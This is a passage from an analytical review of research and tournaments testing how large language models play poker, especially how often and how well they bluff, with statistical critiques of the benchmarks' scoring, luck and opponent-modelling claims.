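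Poker notation may have led the models to mistake this hand for a suited one. The hand appeared in the prompt as `Ah6s`, where the final "s" means spades, but players also write "A6s" for any suited ace-six. Provost and colleagues print five examples of this mistake, two by GPT-5.3 and three by Claude Opus 4.5, and in all five the second card is a spade. If the suits made no difference, that would happen about once in a thousand times. Five selected examples can't confirm this explanation, but an experimenter could easily test it by writing "six of spades" instead. Gupta had already found that ChatGPT's choices depended on how the cards were written in the prompt.

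These errors probably explain only a small part of GPT-5.3's losses. For every 100 hands it played, it misread about two and lost 16 big blinds. The misreadings would have to lose it about eight big blinds each to explain the whole loss, which seems far too much for confusing an offsuit hand with its suited version.

Other misreadings were worse. GPT-4 described three fives on the board as five of a kind, though a deck has only four fives. Claude Opus 4.5 once mistook an eight on the board for a second king and then considered bluffing that it held a king, which would have made sense if the second king had been there.

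Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite kind of error in a hand that Li and colleagues describe. It held 4♥ 7♠ with two more fours on the board, but its explanation described the hand as king-queen with no pair. If it had bet, the bet would have been a value bet according to its cards but a bluff according to its explanation.

### Mistakes that this opponent doesn't punish

Provost and colleagues distinguish value mistakes from frequency mistakes. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy never takes with a given hand and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action the equilibrium strategy does take, but the player takes too often or too rarely. Because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt, their benchmark measures only value mistakes.

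Friedman's example shows how much this can hide. The player has the winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the pot, and an equilibrium opponent calls half of these bets. The table gives the player's average winnings as a share of the pot.

| What the player does with weak hands | Opponent who always calls half the time | Opponent who knows the player's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 37.5% | 25% |
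| Bluffs one time in six | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Always bluffs | 37.5% | −25% |

A bluff against the fixed opponent wins the pot half the time and loses an equal amount the other half, so all three players would get the same score.

In hold'em, unlike in this example, some bluffs lose expected value. A solver may never bluff with a certain hand because holding it makes the opponent less likely to have a hand that would fold, or because the hand could win the showdown without a bet. The program that went all-in every time lost 380.6 bb/100, so wild aggression clearly loses heavily against GTO Wizard AI. A model that loses only 13 or 16 bb/100 can't be bluffing recklessly, but it could still be bluffing far too rarely.

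The match may overstate the skill of a model that bluffs too little. When GPT-5.3 three-bets a pair of aces, GTO Wizard AI continues as often as it would against a player with the right number of bluffs. GPT-5.3's strong hands therefore win more money than they would against an opponent that noticed the lack of bluffs and folded more often. Provost and colleagues think the models are "likely highly exploitable" for this reason, but they didn't measure exploitability or test the models against an opponent that tried to exploit them. They list opponent modelling as a future addition to the benchmark.

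Frequency mistakes also can't explain why the models lost, since this opponent doesn't exploit them. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 must come entirely from value mistakes, apart from any luck the adjustment missed. Provost and colleagues don't break the losses down by type of decision, so they could have come from bad bluffs, bad calls, or strong hands that won too little.

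## Tournaments between language models

A language model opponent, unlike GTO Wizard AI, could notice that a player rarely bluffs and start folding to that player's bets. But nobody knows how well such an opponent plays, and organisers of tournaments between models usually report raw winnings, without correcting for luck with AIVAT or another method.

### Five days at PokerBattle

In late October 2025, nine models began PokerBattle, a five-day no-limit Hold'em game built by the developer Max Pavlov, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes four nine-player tables running at once, with blinds of $10 and $20. Each model had $100,000 in play money and bought in for $2,000 (100 big blinds) at a time. All nine had the same prompt and no tools, but they could keep notes on their opponents.

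TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 over 3,799 hands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Magistral also made a profit. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.6 lost money, and Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll.

Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model lab, reviewed the hands together with the models' reasoning. According to van der Hoeven, she found that the better models played soundly before the flop. o3, Claude and Grok picked opening sizes that suited their positions and had sensible ranges for three-bets and the re-raises that follow them. TechRadar, however, says that models sometimes forgot their position. Livschitz compared the models with regular online players, but a model that had only learned opening charts and forum advice would also resemble those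 players.

The models played worse once community cards were dealt. They based their decisions on the hand they held and took little account of the rest of their range. Provost and colleagues gave the same explanation for the lack of mixing in their charts. In one of the biggest pots, Gemini held a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces. It overestimated how many bluffs o3 could have and put in 500 big blinds, despite recognising that it was often behind.

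Livschitz found very few deliberate bluffs. Many bets that looked like bluffs came from models that had misread their cards or overestimated their equity and meant to bet for value. Yet the models often called because they assumed their opponents were bluffing.

Rarely bluffing is correct when everyone else at the table calls too much. Llama in particular played more than 60% of its hands and was reluctant to fold, and the stronger models responded by trying to play pots against it. The shortage of bluffs at PokerBattle could therefore reflect either poor understanding or a reasonable response to these opponents. The winnings can't show which, though the misread hands are harder to justify.

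### What the style statistics measure

Tournament organisers often describe a model's style with a few numbers that poker players use for each other.

| Statistic | How to calculate it | Connection with bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hands played (VPIP) | Hands in which the player puts in chips by choice before the flop, divided by all hands | A player who enters with more weak hands has more candidates for later bluffs |
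| Share raised preflop (PFR) | Hands raised before the flop, divided by all hands | Some raises with weak hands aim to win the blinds at once |
| Aggression factor (AF) | Bets and raises divided by calls | Counts bluffs and value bets alike |
| Average bet | Postflop bet divided by the pot | Larger river bets should include more bluffs |

The first two depend heavily on the number of players. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle's Game Arena would hold a knockout of two-player matches between its top eight models from 2 to 4 February 2026. The models' recorded opening rates, all above 50%, would be reckless at a nine-player table.

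Aggression is the statistic people most easily mistake for bluffing. Suppose two players each bet 40 times and call 20 times, for an aggression factor of 2. The first bets only strong hands, while the second bets 30 strong hands and 10 bluffs, the right mixture for half-pot bets on the river. Their statistics are identical, but an opponent with a middling hand should fold to every bet by the first player and gains nothing by doing so against the second. The first player could also raise the factor to 4 by calling half as often, without ever bluffing.

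The average bet size can also mislead. A player who bets the full pot with strong hands and a quarter of it with weak ones may have an unremarkable average, even though opponents could tell from each bet how strong the hand is. To judge bluffing, an analyst needs to know the private cards the player held for each bet, with the bets grouped by size and betting round.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) shows that playing style alone explains little about how well models do. Seventeen models played 20,000 hands at ten-player tables, in games of 100 hands with no rebuys. GPT 5.2, which came first, played many hands with steady aggression and had the best record at showdown. Gemini 3 Flash came third while playing far fewer hands and betting less. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most aggressive, betting or raising in 57.2% of its postflop decisions. Llama 4 Maverick did badly by playing many hands passively.

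A good showdown record doesn't necessarily show that a player is betting well. A player who makes half-pot river bets with the right number of bluffs should lose a quarter of the showdowns when called. One who never bluffs will win more of these showdowns but may earn less than they could.

Language models also show some preference for aggression when they write programs to play poker. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, the leading models wrote balanced or aggressive programs, while weaker models wrote more defensive ones. Because the programs made the decisions at the table, this result is more about the strategies the models design than about how they play themselves.

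### A bluffing score based on six bluffs

In *Poker Arena*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Singla, Garg and Singh tried to measure skill more directly. Seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands, or 1,000 hands in all. Every model started each session with $1,000 in chips, and the blinds rose every five hands, from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100.

The models received much more help than a default prompt gives, with pot odds already calculated, statistics on each opponent's style, and advice to think in ranges and plan ahead. Afterwards, the researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine skills: bet sizing, bluffing, reading opponents, composure after a loss, adaptability, prediction, mixing, factual accuracy and use of position.

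| Model | Chips won or lost | 95% interval | Sessions won | Rank on average skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | +6,720 to +26,351 | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | −2,623 to +9,957 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | −6,141 to +4,398 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | −7,730 to +5,945 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | −7,240 to +3,205 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Max | −2,785 | −8,028 to +2,701 | 7 | 3 |
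| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | −18,206 to −6,693 | 3 | 7 |

Grok had the highest bluffing score, 0.83. Singla and colleagues count any postflop bet or raise with less than 35% equity as a bluff, and calculate

score = 0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × board + 0.15 × (0.5 × weak calls / bluff rate).

Success is the share of bluffs that made everyone else fold. Intent is the share of bluffs in which another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judged that the player knew its hand was weak. Board is the share of bluffs made on a "favourable" board. Weak calls are the share of postflop calls made with less than 35% equity, and the bluff rate is the share of postflop bets and raises that were bluffs.

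Grok's score is based on six bluffs. Four worked, all six were intentional, and five came on favourable boards. The paper's threshold for full confidence is 20 bluffs.

The board score means very little. A board counts as favourable if it contains an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if it has no card above a nine. About 83% of all flops qualify, and the share grows as more cards are dealt. Grok's score of five out of six is also 83%, so it would be expected to do about as well by ignoring the board.

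More seriously, the formula rewards a model for bluffing rarely. Only 5.5% of Grok's postflop bets and raises were bluffs. On the river, even a quarter-pot bet should be a bluff 17% of the time, and the proportion can be higher on earlier rounds. Some early sessions have no equity figures, so the count of bluffs may be too low. But if Grok had bluffed four times as often with the same success, its score would have dropped by about 0.11, because the bluff rate is in the denominator of the last term. Grok also had the highest aggression factor of the seven models, at 3.34, but it apparently had at least a decent hand nearly every time it bet.

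In one hand that Singla and colleagues present as a bluff, Grok held A♥ 8♣ on a board of 2♦ 10♦ 3♠ 2♣ and bet $105 into a $155 pot. Its reasoning was that it had missed the board and that its opponent, DeepSeek, tended to fold to repeated bets. DeepSeek folded K♣ J♣.

DeepSeek folded the worse hand. Grok's ace was ahead, and DeepSeek could overtake it only with a king or a jack, six of the 44 unseen cards. If both players had checked to the end, Grok would have won about 86% of the time, so the fold gained Grok roughly $21 of the $155 pot. Grok couldn't see DeepSeek's cards, which might have made a pair, and its reasoning clearly shows that it intended to bluff. Still, counting folds as successful bluffs gives full credit even when the folded hand was already losing.

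### Position and bet size

The position score measures whether a model plays more hands from later seats and how close its rates are to a solver-based reference. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.83, and Kimi scored lowest, at 0.26, because it played too many hands from every seat. These scores aren't useful evidence because the published figures conflict. One table has Gemini playing at least 26% of its hands from every seat, but the paper elsewhere gives its overall rate as 14.8%. An overall rate can't be lower than the lowest rate for any seat, so at least one set of numbers is wrong or measures something else.

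Singla and colleagues score bet sizing by comparing how often a model uses each size with a reference distribution. They make separate comparisons for value bets, three-bets, four-bets (the next re-raise), bets larger than the pot, and continuation bets, which a player makes on the flop after raising before it. DeepSeek did best, at 0.79, and Kimi worst, at 0.36. There is no category for bluffs. A model could match every reference distribution and still make all its large bets with strong hands, so the score doesn't measure whether a model adjusts its bluffing to the pot odds it gives the caller.

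The mixing score goes up when a model takes different actions in the same seat and betting round, regardless of the cards it holds. It therefore doesn't measure random play, because a player who always raises good hands and always folds bad ones would also score well.

Some of the factual scoring also looks doubtful. In one example of Kimi's supposed errors, Kimi holds J♥ Q♥ on a board of 4♥ 2♥ 9♦ 6♥ and describes its hand as a queen-high flush. The paper corrects this to a flush draw, but Kimi's two hearts and the three on the board make a flush. The paper also marks Kimi down for mentioning the ace and king of hearts, which nobody had shown. Kimi's point was that an opponent might hold one of them, which a player thinking about ranges should consider.

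### First place and luck

At a $20 big blind, o3's $36,691 is 1,835 big blinds, or 48.3 bb/100 over 3,799 hands. How much of this could be luck depends on the standard deviation, the typical swing over 100 hands.

Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot*, a list of match results, gives a 95% interval of ±12.9 bb/100 for a program called SpinGPT over 30,000 hands. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 6.6. The match has 300 blocks of 100 hands, so the standard deviation of one block is 6.6 × √300, or about 114 big blinds. The standard errors that Provost and colleagues report suggest a standard deviation of about 80 big blinds without AIVAT's variance reduction.

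Both figures come from two-player games. At a table of nine, a player folds more hands and the swings are usually smaller, though pots of 500 big blinds increase them. Using 114 bb/100 as a rough standard deviation, the standard error over 3,799 hands is 114/√37.99, or 18.5 bb/100.

| Model | Winnings, bb/100 | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +48.3 | +12 to +85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +44.3 | +8 to +81 |
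| Grok | +37.9 | +2 to +74 |
| Kimi K2 | −18.4 | −55 to +18 |

o3 was probably a winning player in this field, though the top result out of nine is likely to have had some luck in it. Its lead over Claude is another matter. The gap is 4 bb/100, and the standard error of a difference between two such results is about 26. The models would have needed around 620,000 hands each for a gap that small to stand out.

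Even if the standard deviation were only about 25 big blinds per 100 hands, as the intervals for two other programs on Wizwand's list imply, the gap would be less than one standard error. The standard deviation would have to be under 9 for the gap to support the ranking. A player who lost a single 100-big-blind stack in the entire event and otherwise broke exactly even would exceed that.

The ICML tournament has a slightly clearer leader. In a session-by-session comparison, Claude's lead over Grok is 1.9 standard errors. Five of the 50 sessions produced 62% of Claude's winnings, and its median session earned just 75 chips. In the biggest pot of its best session, Claude re-raised with A♥ Q♥ before the flop, and GPT-5.4 went all-in. Claude won the pot, after estimating that it would have about a 40% chance against the strong hands it expected if GPT-5.4 went all-in.

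To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI replayed the same deals with the players in different seats, as Dai and colleagues did. It used ten sets of deals and ten seating plans for its first ten models. The results were still very noisy, and a model that won in one seating could go broke early in another. When several models received the same pair of aces in the same seat, with the same final board, their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

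The model that gained 467 misjudged its stack in a hand that Vals AI praises for "excellent value extraction". It started with 209 chips and put in 120 before the flop, which left 89. It then announced a bet of 150, described this as a third of its stack, and expected to have 59 left.

Vals AI rates models with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from the order in which players finish. GPT 5.2 is rated 1131.8 and DeepSeek V3.2 is rated 1090.3. With TrueSkill's usual settings, that gap means GPT 5.2 should finish ahead in about 57% of their games.

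Some of the newer projects are much bigger. In June 2026, dev.fun (2026) opened an arena, also called Poker Arena, in which more than 30,000 registered agents played 1.2 million six-player hands in a week. Spread evenly over full tables, that is only about 240 hands per agent, and over so few hands luck can shift an agent's win rate by about 70 bb/100 in either direction. The event's public data should be more useful than its rankings. An early sample contains about 41,000 decisions from 39 systems, with the reasoning behind them. However, entrants could give their agents solvers, so a well-judged bluff in the open competition may have come from a solver. A separate research track holds the language model and the game software constant.

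Softmax runs a ladder for AI players that deals each shuffled deck twice, with the seats rotated by half a table. The ladder also includes Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em, for which Softmax calculates exploitability. Failing to bluff when optimal play requires it would make a player more exploitable.

### Winning against weak players

The three leaders at PokerBattle won $99,128 between them, while Llama lost $100,000. Not all of Llama's chips went directly to the leaders, but there would have been far less to win without such a weak player at the table.

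A player who folds every hand at a nine-player table loses one and a half big blinds every nine hands, or 16.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Kimi lost about as much, at 18.4 bb/100. Llama lost at least 132 bb/100, nearly eight times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

Two-player matches show the same thing. In Matthew Ohanian's *LLM Poker Arena* (2026), a third project with almost the same name, six models played 15 matches of 1,000 hands each. GPT-5 won an average of 143 big blinds per 100 hands, almost twice the most its opponents could have lost by folding every hand (75). DeepSeek won the most hands but had the worst result, presumably because it won small pots and lost large ones.

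Sound bluffing frequencies hardly matter against opponents who call too often, because a model can profit by waiting for strong hands and betting them. A model that plays this way may finish first in a tournament, and might even place ahead of a solver that would easily beat it head-to-head.

Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips in the ICML tournament, and Kimi lost about two-thirds of the chips that the losing models gave up. Against GTO Wizard AI, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 bb/100 after adjustment for luck, although it had a different prompt and only one opponent in that test. Its tournament win over six other language models is not evidence that it plays nearly as well as a solver.

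Singla and colleagues put more emphasis on the fact that Claude won the most chips but ranked only fifth on average skill. They suggest that a model with even skills and no glaring weakness wins more than one with a few outstanding skills. That may be true, but the skill averages were very close, at 0.575 for Claude and 0.614 for first-ranked Grok, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Given how the bluffing score works, Claude's fifth place also isn't good evidence that it bluffs worse than the models ranked above it.

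### Playing with and without notes

Singla and colleagues also tested whether memory from earlier play helps. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten sessions of ten hands with notes from a previous tournament, and played the same deals without the notes. The table shows the average chips won per session with and without the notes.

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
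| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | 0.087 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | 0.099 |

According to the main text, condition A had the notes, so memory helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two. But the appendix labels condition A as the one without memory, which reverses all three conclusions. None of the differences is statistically significant.

Singla and colleagues' account of Claude's A♥ Q♥ hand is similarly inconsistent. In its reasoning, Claude cited a note that Grok tended to fold to re-raises, and Grok did fold. The researchers credit notes built up over earlier sessions, but they also write that every session in the main tournament began with an empty memory. If the note came from the same session, Claude had at most 16 hands to base it on. Livschitz also saw models at PokerBattle make large adjustments after a few hands and seldom use the cards their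 opponents had shown.

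## Experiments on adapting to an opponent

To adapt to an opponent, a model has to work out correctly from the record of earlier hands how that opponent plays, then change its own betting. It should bluff more against someone who folds too much and stop bluffing against someone who never folds. The models at PokerBattle made large adjustments after a few hands, but the published accounts don't measure whether those adjustments suited the opponents.

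### Asking GPT-4 what its opponent believes

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, made an early attempt to draw this out of a language model. They had GPT-4 play Leduc Hold'em without any training on the game, guided by a series of prompts. The prompts relied on theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and intend. At each decision GPT-4 had to

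1. describe, from the record of earlier games, how the opponent plays with each card, and explain its own past wins and losses;
2. give a probability for each card the opponent might now hold;
3. list several plans, predict the opponent's reply to each one, estimate the chances of winning, and choose.

Another prompt asked what the opponent, who sees only GPT-4's bets, would believe about GPT-4's style and when those bets would influence the opponent.

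The opponents were four of the kinds of program that Dai and colleagues later used. GPT-4 played 100 games against each.

| Opponent | How the opponent played | GPT-4's response | GPT-4's result in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | Tended to fold weak hands, bluffed occasionally | Raised often | −22 |
| DMC | Often raised with its weakest and strongest hands | Raised less, called and folded more | +24 |
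| NFSP | Always called, never folded | Raised less than against CFR+, called more | +142 |
| DQN | Raised most strong and middling hands, never folded | Raised least of all | +45 |

GPT-3.5 with the same prompts lost 200 chips to DQN and 126 to CFR+. If players typically win or lose four to six chips per game, luck alone could shift the total over 100 games by about 40 to 60 chips, so GPT-4's win over NFSP is the only win clearly larger than luck would explain.

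Two of the four opponents never folded, so no bluff could work against them, and GPT-4 raised less against both than against CFR+. But Guo and colleagues counted all raises together, so we can't tell from the lower total whether GPT-4 stopped bluffing, as it should have, or raised good hands less often.

A player's raising rate can also differ between opponents even if the player doesn't adapt. Someone who always bets after a check and calls after a bet will look more aggressive against a passive opponent than against an aggressive one. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the same decision with the same card early and late in a match.

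Guo and colleagues also removed the prompts about the opponent's cards and beliefs. GPT-4 still reviewed the record of earlier games, but it checked and called more, and lost 89 chips to CFR+ and 72 to DMC. When they restored the prompt about the opponent's cards, it folded more and lost 26 to DMC. When they also restored the prompt about the opponent's beliefs, it raised most often and won 24.

The record alone had little effect, but the prompts made GPT-4 bluff more. It is less clear whether they made it bluff more against the right opponents, because the full set of prompts made it more aggressive in general. The planning prompt even included the suggestion that GPT-4 could speak or stay silent "to confuse your opponent". Giving GPT-4 the record of a different opponent would have shown how much the record's contents mattered.

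GPT-4 also saw the opponent's card after every game, even if somebody had folded, which is an advantage that real players lack. Without this information, it bluffed less, and over 50 games its loss to CFR+ grew from 16 chips to 45, while its win over DMC shrank from 36 to 18.

### Three copies of Claude, with and without notes

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, dropped most of this guidance to see whether models would describe their opponents on their own. In each session, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of no-limit Hold'em, with blinds of 50 and 100 and 10,000 chips each. In half the sessions, the players could write notes to a file between hands and read them later. In the other half, the researchers forbade them to create or open files. In half the sessions of each kind, the players also received strategy advice on pot odds, position and starting hands. Each combination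 had five sessions, for a total of 20 sessions and about 6,000 observations of one player in one hand.

The players with notes began labelling opponents within the first seven hands, with phrases such as "aggressive player". By hands 8 to 15, they were making predictions, for example that an opponent who bets the flop and checks the turn probably has a weak hand. By hands 14 to 20, many players were writing about what an opponent thought of them.

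Lin and Hou distinguished plain bluffs, which are raises with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, from justified bluffs, which a player makes because it predicts that the particular opponent will fold. One player noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", then raised with a nine and a six in three successive rounds until Doyle folded.

| Notes | Strategy advice | Hands with a plain bluff | Hands with a justified bluff |
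|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling. But memory had no consistent effect on plain bluffs. Players with notes made more of them than players without notes when they also had strategy advice, and fewer when they didn't. These rates can't be compared with a solver's, because they are shares of hands played, while a solver's bluffing frequency is a share of bets.

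### Could a player without notes have scored?

Lin and Hou's argument rests mostly on the scores of 0, which probably result from the scoring method. Claude read the note files and rated each player's understanding of its opponents from 0 (nothing about any opponent) to 5 (reasoning about an opponent's view of the player). A player without a note file therefore scored 0 however well it understood its opponents. The perfect separation between the groups, which Lin and Hou report as their most striking result, would have appeared in any case.

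The same problem very likely affects the justified bluffs. To count one, the coder must find a prediction that the opponent will fold, and the notes are the only place to look that the Methods section mentions. The section also gives no separate procedure for identifying bluffs. The players without notes still had the same game information in their context window, the text a model can read when it acts. One of them may well have bluffed because Doyle had just folded three times, but there would be no notes file recording that prediction. A fair comparison would use the reasoning before each bet in all 20 sessions.

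Lin and Hou acknowledge part of this. The players with notes were invited to write about the game, while the others were told not to, and they suggest adding a group that reflects on its opponents but can't keep those reflections. Their description of the modelling as unprompted also needs qualifying, because the players without strategy advice were told to "track opponents".

The coder, Claude, was the same model as the players. As a check, GPT-4o rated 127 of the 2,950 saved copies of the notes and agreed closely with Claude, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A simple keyword program reached 0.44. Both checks covered only the notes, so neither tested whether Claude identified bluffs correctly.

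### Did the notes change the play?

The bets would be better evidence. Lin and Hou compared how a player played before and after it first labelled an opponent, in 43 cases, using a measure that combined its raising rate, its bet sizes and how often it folded to a raise. The average shift was 0.51, compared with 0.27 for players without notes, whose play was split at arbitrary points. A significance test on the before-and-after changes didn't detect a reliable change (*p* = 0.26).

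Even the larger average may be an artefact, because the first labels came within about seven hands and a rate based on so few hands is very noisy. The typical error in the difference between two rates is proportional to √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hands before and after the split. This is 0.39 for 7 and 93 hands, and 0.20 for 50 and 50. A player who never changed anything would therefore seem to shift about twice as much with the early split as with a split in the middle. The reported ratio, 0.51 to 0.27, is 1.9, so the whole difference could be noise if the arbitrary splits fell near the middle of the sessions.

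The combined shift also doesn't measure the direction of a change, so a player who labels an opponent as someone who never folds and then starts bluffing him counts as having adapted.

The labels were often wrong. Of the 56 that Lin and Hou could check against the opponent's actual play, 31 (55.4%) had the right direction, while random guessing would average 28. The players did use stronger language about opponents who differed more from the rest of the table (correlation 0.36). They seem to have been better at noticing that an opponent was unusual than at identifying how.

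Labels of this quality are worth very little. Suppose half of opponents fold to half-pot bets about 43% of the time and the other half about 23%, ten points above and below the break-even rate. On average, a bluff gains about 15% of the pot against the first group and loses about 15% against the second. A player who bluffs only opponents it has labelled as folders, and is right 55.4% of the time, gains an average of 1.6% of the pot per bluff.

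The labels may have been poor partly because all three players were the same model with the same instructions, so most of the differences between them over a few hands would have been due to chance.

Lin and Hou give two further weak signs that the notes mattered. One is that players with notes and advice followed a simple preflop chart in 67% of decisions, compared with 79% for players with advice alone. Lin and Hou interpret this as departing from optimal play to exploit opponents. But the chart is a tight-aggressive rule of thumb for raising the best 15% or 25% of hands, depending on position, and folding the rest. That is well below the 45% to 55% that Lin and Hou themselves consider right for three players. Players who deviated from the chart could have been exploiting an opponent, playing worse, or playing better against everyone.

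The other sign is the gap between the richest and poorest player at the end of a session, which averaged 45,246 chips with notes and advice and 22,535 with advice alone. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.15). The larger figure is impossible as described, because three stacks of 10,000 make only 30,000 chips. Perhaps players who went broke received new stacks. Either everyone at a table had notes or nobody did, so a wide gap shows only that the chips moved around more. Seating players with notes against players without them would show whether notes help players win money, which the inconsistently labelled comparison from ICML 2026 left open.

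### A stronger test: opponents that follow a script

To test whether a model adapts its bluffs, a researcher should control the opponent. Two simple programs would be enough, one that folds to every bet and one that calls every bet. The model would first play a sound opponent, then one of these programs, without being told of the change. The researcher would compare how often the model bluffs before and after the switch, with the same weak hands and the same pot and bet sizes.

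The model should bluff less against the script that always calls and more against the other. In a game like Hold'em, it should also bet more of its good hands for value against the script that always calls. This increase in value betting distinguishes a player who has understood the opponent from one who has only become timid after a few failed bluffs.

It wouldn't take many hands to identify an opponent who always folds or always calls. A sound opponent folds to a half-pot bluff a third of the time, so four folds in a row would happen by chance about once in 81 attempts. Calls are more common, so it would take eleven in a row to provide equally strong evidence. A model that adapts well to its opponents should therefore start bluffing the folder sooner than it stops bluffing the caller. Southey and colleagues have already shown that programs using Bayesian statistics can learn quickly enough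 to exploit an opponent, so the task is feasible.

The experimenter also needs about 60 weak hands before the change and 60 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bluffing from 25% to 50%. The prompt should not name the opponent's style, and some runs should substitute a different opponent's record to check whether any long record changes how the model plays.

No published study appears to have run this test on a language model and counted the bluffs. Suitable scripted opponents already exist. Murgoci and colleagues wrote some for Leduc Hold'em, including one that always calls and one that folds 95% of the time, but used them with a neural network trained on poker.

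### The nearest experiments

The closest experiment is in *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026). Three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters played Kuhn poker, Leduc Hold'em and three other games against several opponents, including one that always bets. The models played with no memory, with a running summary, or with a summary and a transcript of recent hands.

Adapting to an opponent can triple a player's winnings in Kuhn poker. Against an opponent who always bets and calls every bet, a bluff never works. The best reply is to check and fold every jack and to call with every queen and king. This loses one chip with the jack, breaks even on average with the queen and wins two chips with the king, for an average win of a third of a chip per hand. An equilibrium player folds too many queens to this opponent and wins only a ninth of a chip per hand.

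Kingston and colleagues measured adaptation by comparing winnings in the first 1,000 hands with those in the next 1,000. All 30 results for the language models, across five games and two kinds of memory, were inconclusive. The researchers also tested the measure on a program that does adapt. In Kuhn poker, the program won 0.14 chips per hand over the first 100 hands and 0.34 after that, almost exactly the increase expected from switching from equilibrium play to the best reply. This increase barely showed up in the measure because the program had finished learning long before hand 1,000. The results therefore don't show whether the language models adapted, and the study reports no bluffing rates that could settle the question.

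Another of its results suggests that, in any experiment with notes, a change in play isn't necessarily evidence of learning. Without memory, a model called OLMo ignored its card in Kuhn poker and always took the same action in a given seat. With a transcript of recent hands, the share of decisions it made in this fixed way fell from 100% to 29%. The information in the transcript may not have caused this drop, because Kingston and colleagues didn't test a text of the same length with no information in it, and slightly increasing the randomness of OLMo's output removed the fixed play even without memory.

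*EpiAgent* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a model's opinion of its opponent. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for the purpose, played five-round games of Kuhn poker against opponents with an assigned style, such as folding or calling too much. The model named the opponent's style before acting, and the researchers then replaced its answer with a random style or the true one.

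| Style given to the model | Average reward, first seat | Average reward, second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The true style | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The order is the same in both seats and is what one would expect if the model used the information. But the gaps are small for evaluation runs of 128 games. If the reward is the total number of chips won over five rounds, luck alone typically moves a run's average by more than a quarter of a chip. Training had also rewarded the model for acting on its guesses, so the results are weak evidence about models with a default prompt.

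In the *Game Arena* matches, larger models saw the full record of up to 100 hands, with both players' cards revealed after each hand, so that they could adapt. The published poker results don't show how their play changed during a session, but the project has released the hands, so anyone could compare early bluffs with late ones.

*SAGE* tests a method that gives the model an estimate of the opponent's style as well as the equilibrium frequencies. The opponents were mostly language models instructed to play in a certain style. Halfway through one match in Leduc Hold'em, a tight-aggressive opponent became a calling station. After the switch, the model with the full method won 19 chips, the plain model won 17, and an equilibrium program won 15. The equilibrium program never changes its strategy, so most of these winnings came from facing a weaker opponent rather than from adapting to it.

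The Suspicion-Agent prompts did no better in the same study. Over 60 games against each of six styles, the model using them won 0.717 chips per game, compared with 0.778 for the plain model, and used about 14 times as much text. The difference is small enough that luck could easily explain it, but the results show no sign of the gain that Guo and colleagues found.

In one bluff from *SAGE*, the model gave a reason that its own estimates barely supported. It held a jack, the public card was a king, and the equilibrium strategy checks 99.3% of the time. The model bet, explaining that its opponent was probably a "nit" who folds too often, and it won the pot. It based this on an estimated 17.6% probability that the opponent had that style, when an even split across the six possible styles would give 16.7%. Its estimate for a tight-aggressive player was 17.3%, and the name of the saved file suggests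 that this was the opponent's actual style. The bluff would still count as justified under Lin and Hou's definition.

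## What models say, and the language of poker writing

In the *SAGE* experiment, a model won a pot by bluffing with a jack, although its own estimates barely supported the reason it gave. The result of a hand can't reveal that kind of fault, so some researchers also study the models' explanations. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues sampled 20 written explanations from each of five language models playing Leduc and limit Hold'em. They checked whether the models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out the odds, got facts wrong, or chose actions that contradicted their explanations.

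### The flaws in two hands

GPT-4o's play with K♠ 10♣ in limit Hold'em contained all three. The model was in the small blind before the flop, and calling would have cost one chip for a chance to win the three in the pot, so it needed to win only a quarter of the time. Lin, Dai and colleagues put the hand's equity at about 60%. In its explanation, GPT-4o first described the hand as playable against one opponent, then as too weak to continue profitably. It added that folding "avoids marginal spots", which is common advice that ignores the pot odds. It also treated acting first after the flop as an advantage. It concluded that calling was the best decision, but it folded.

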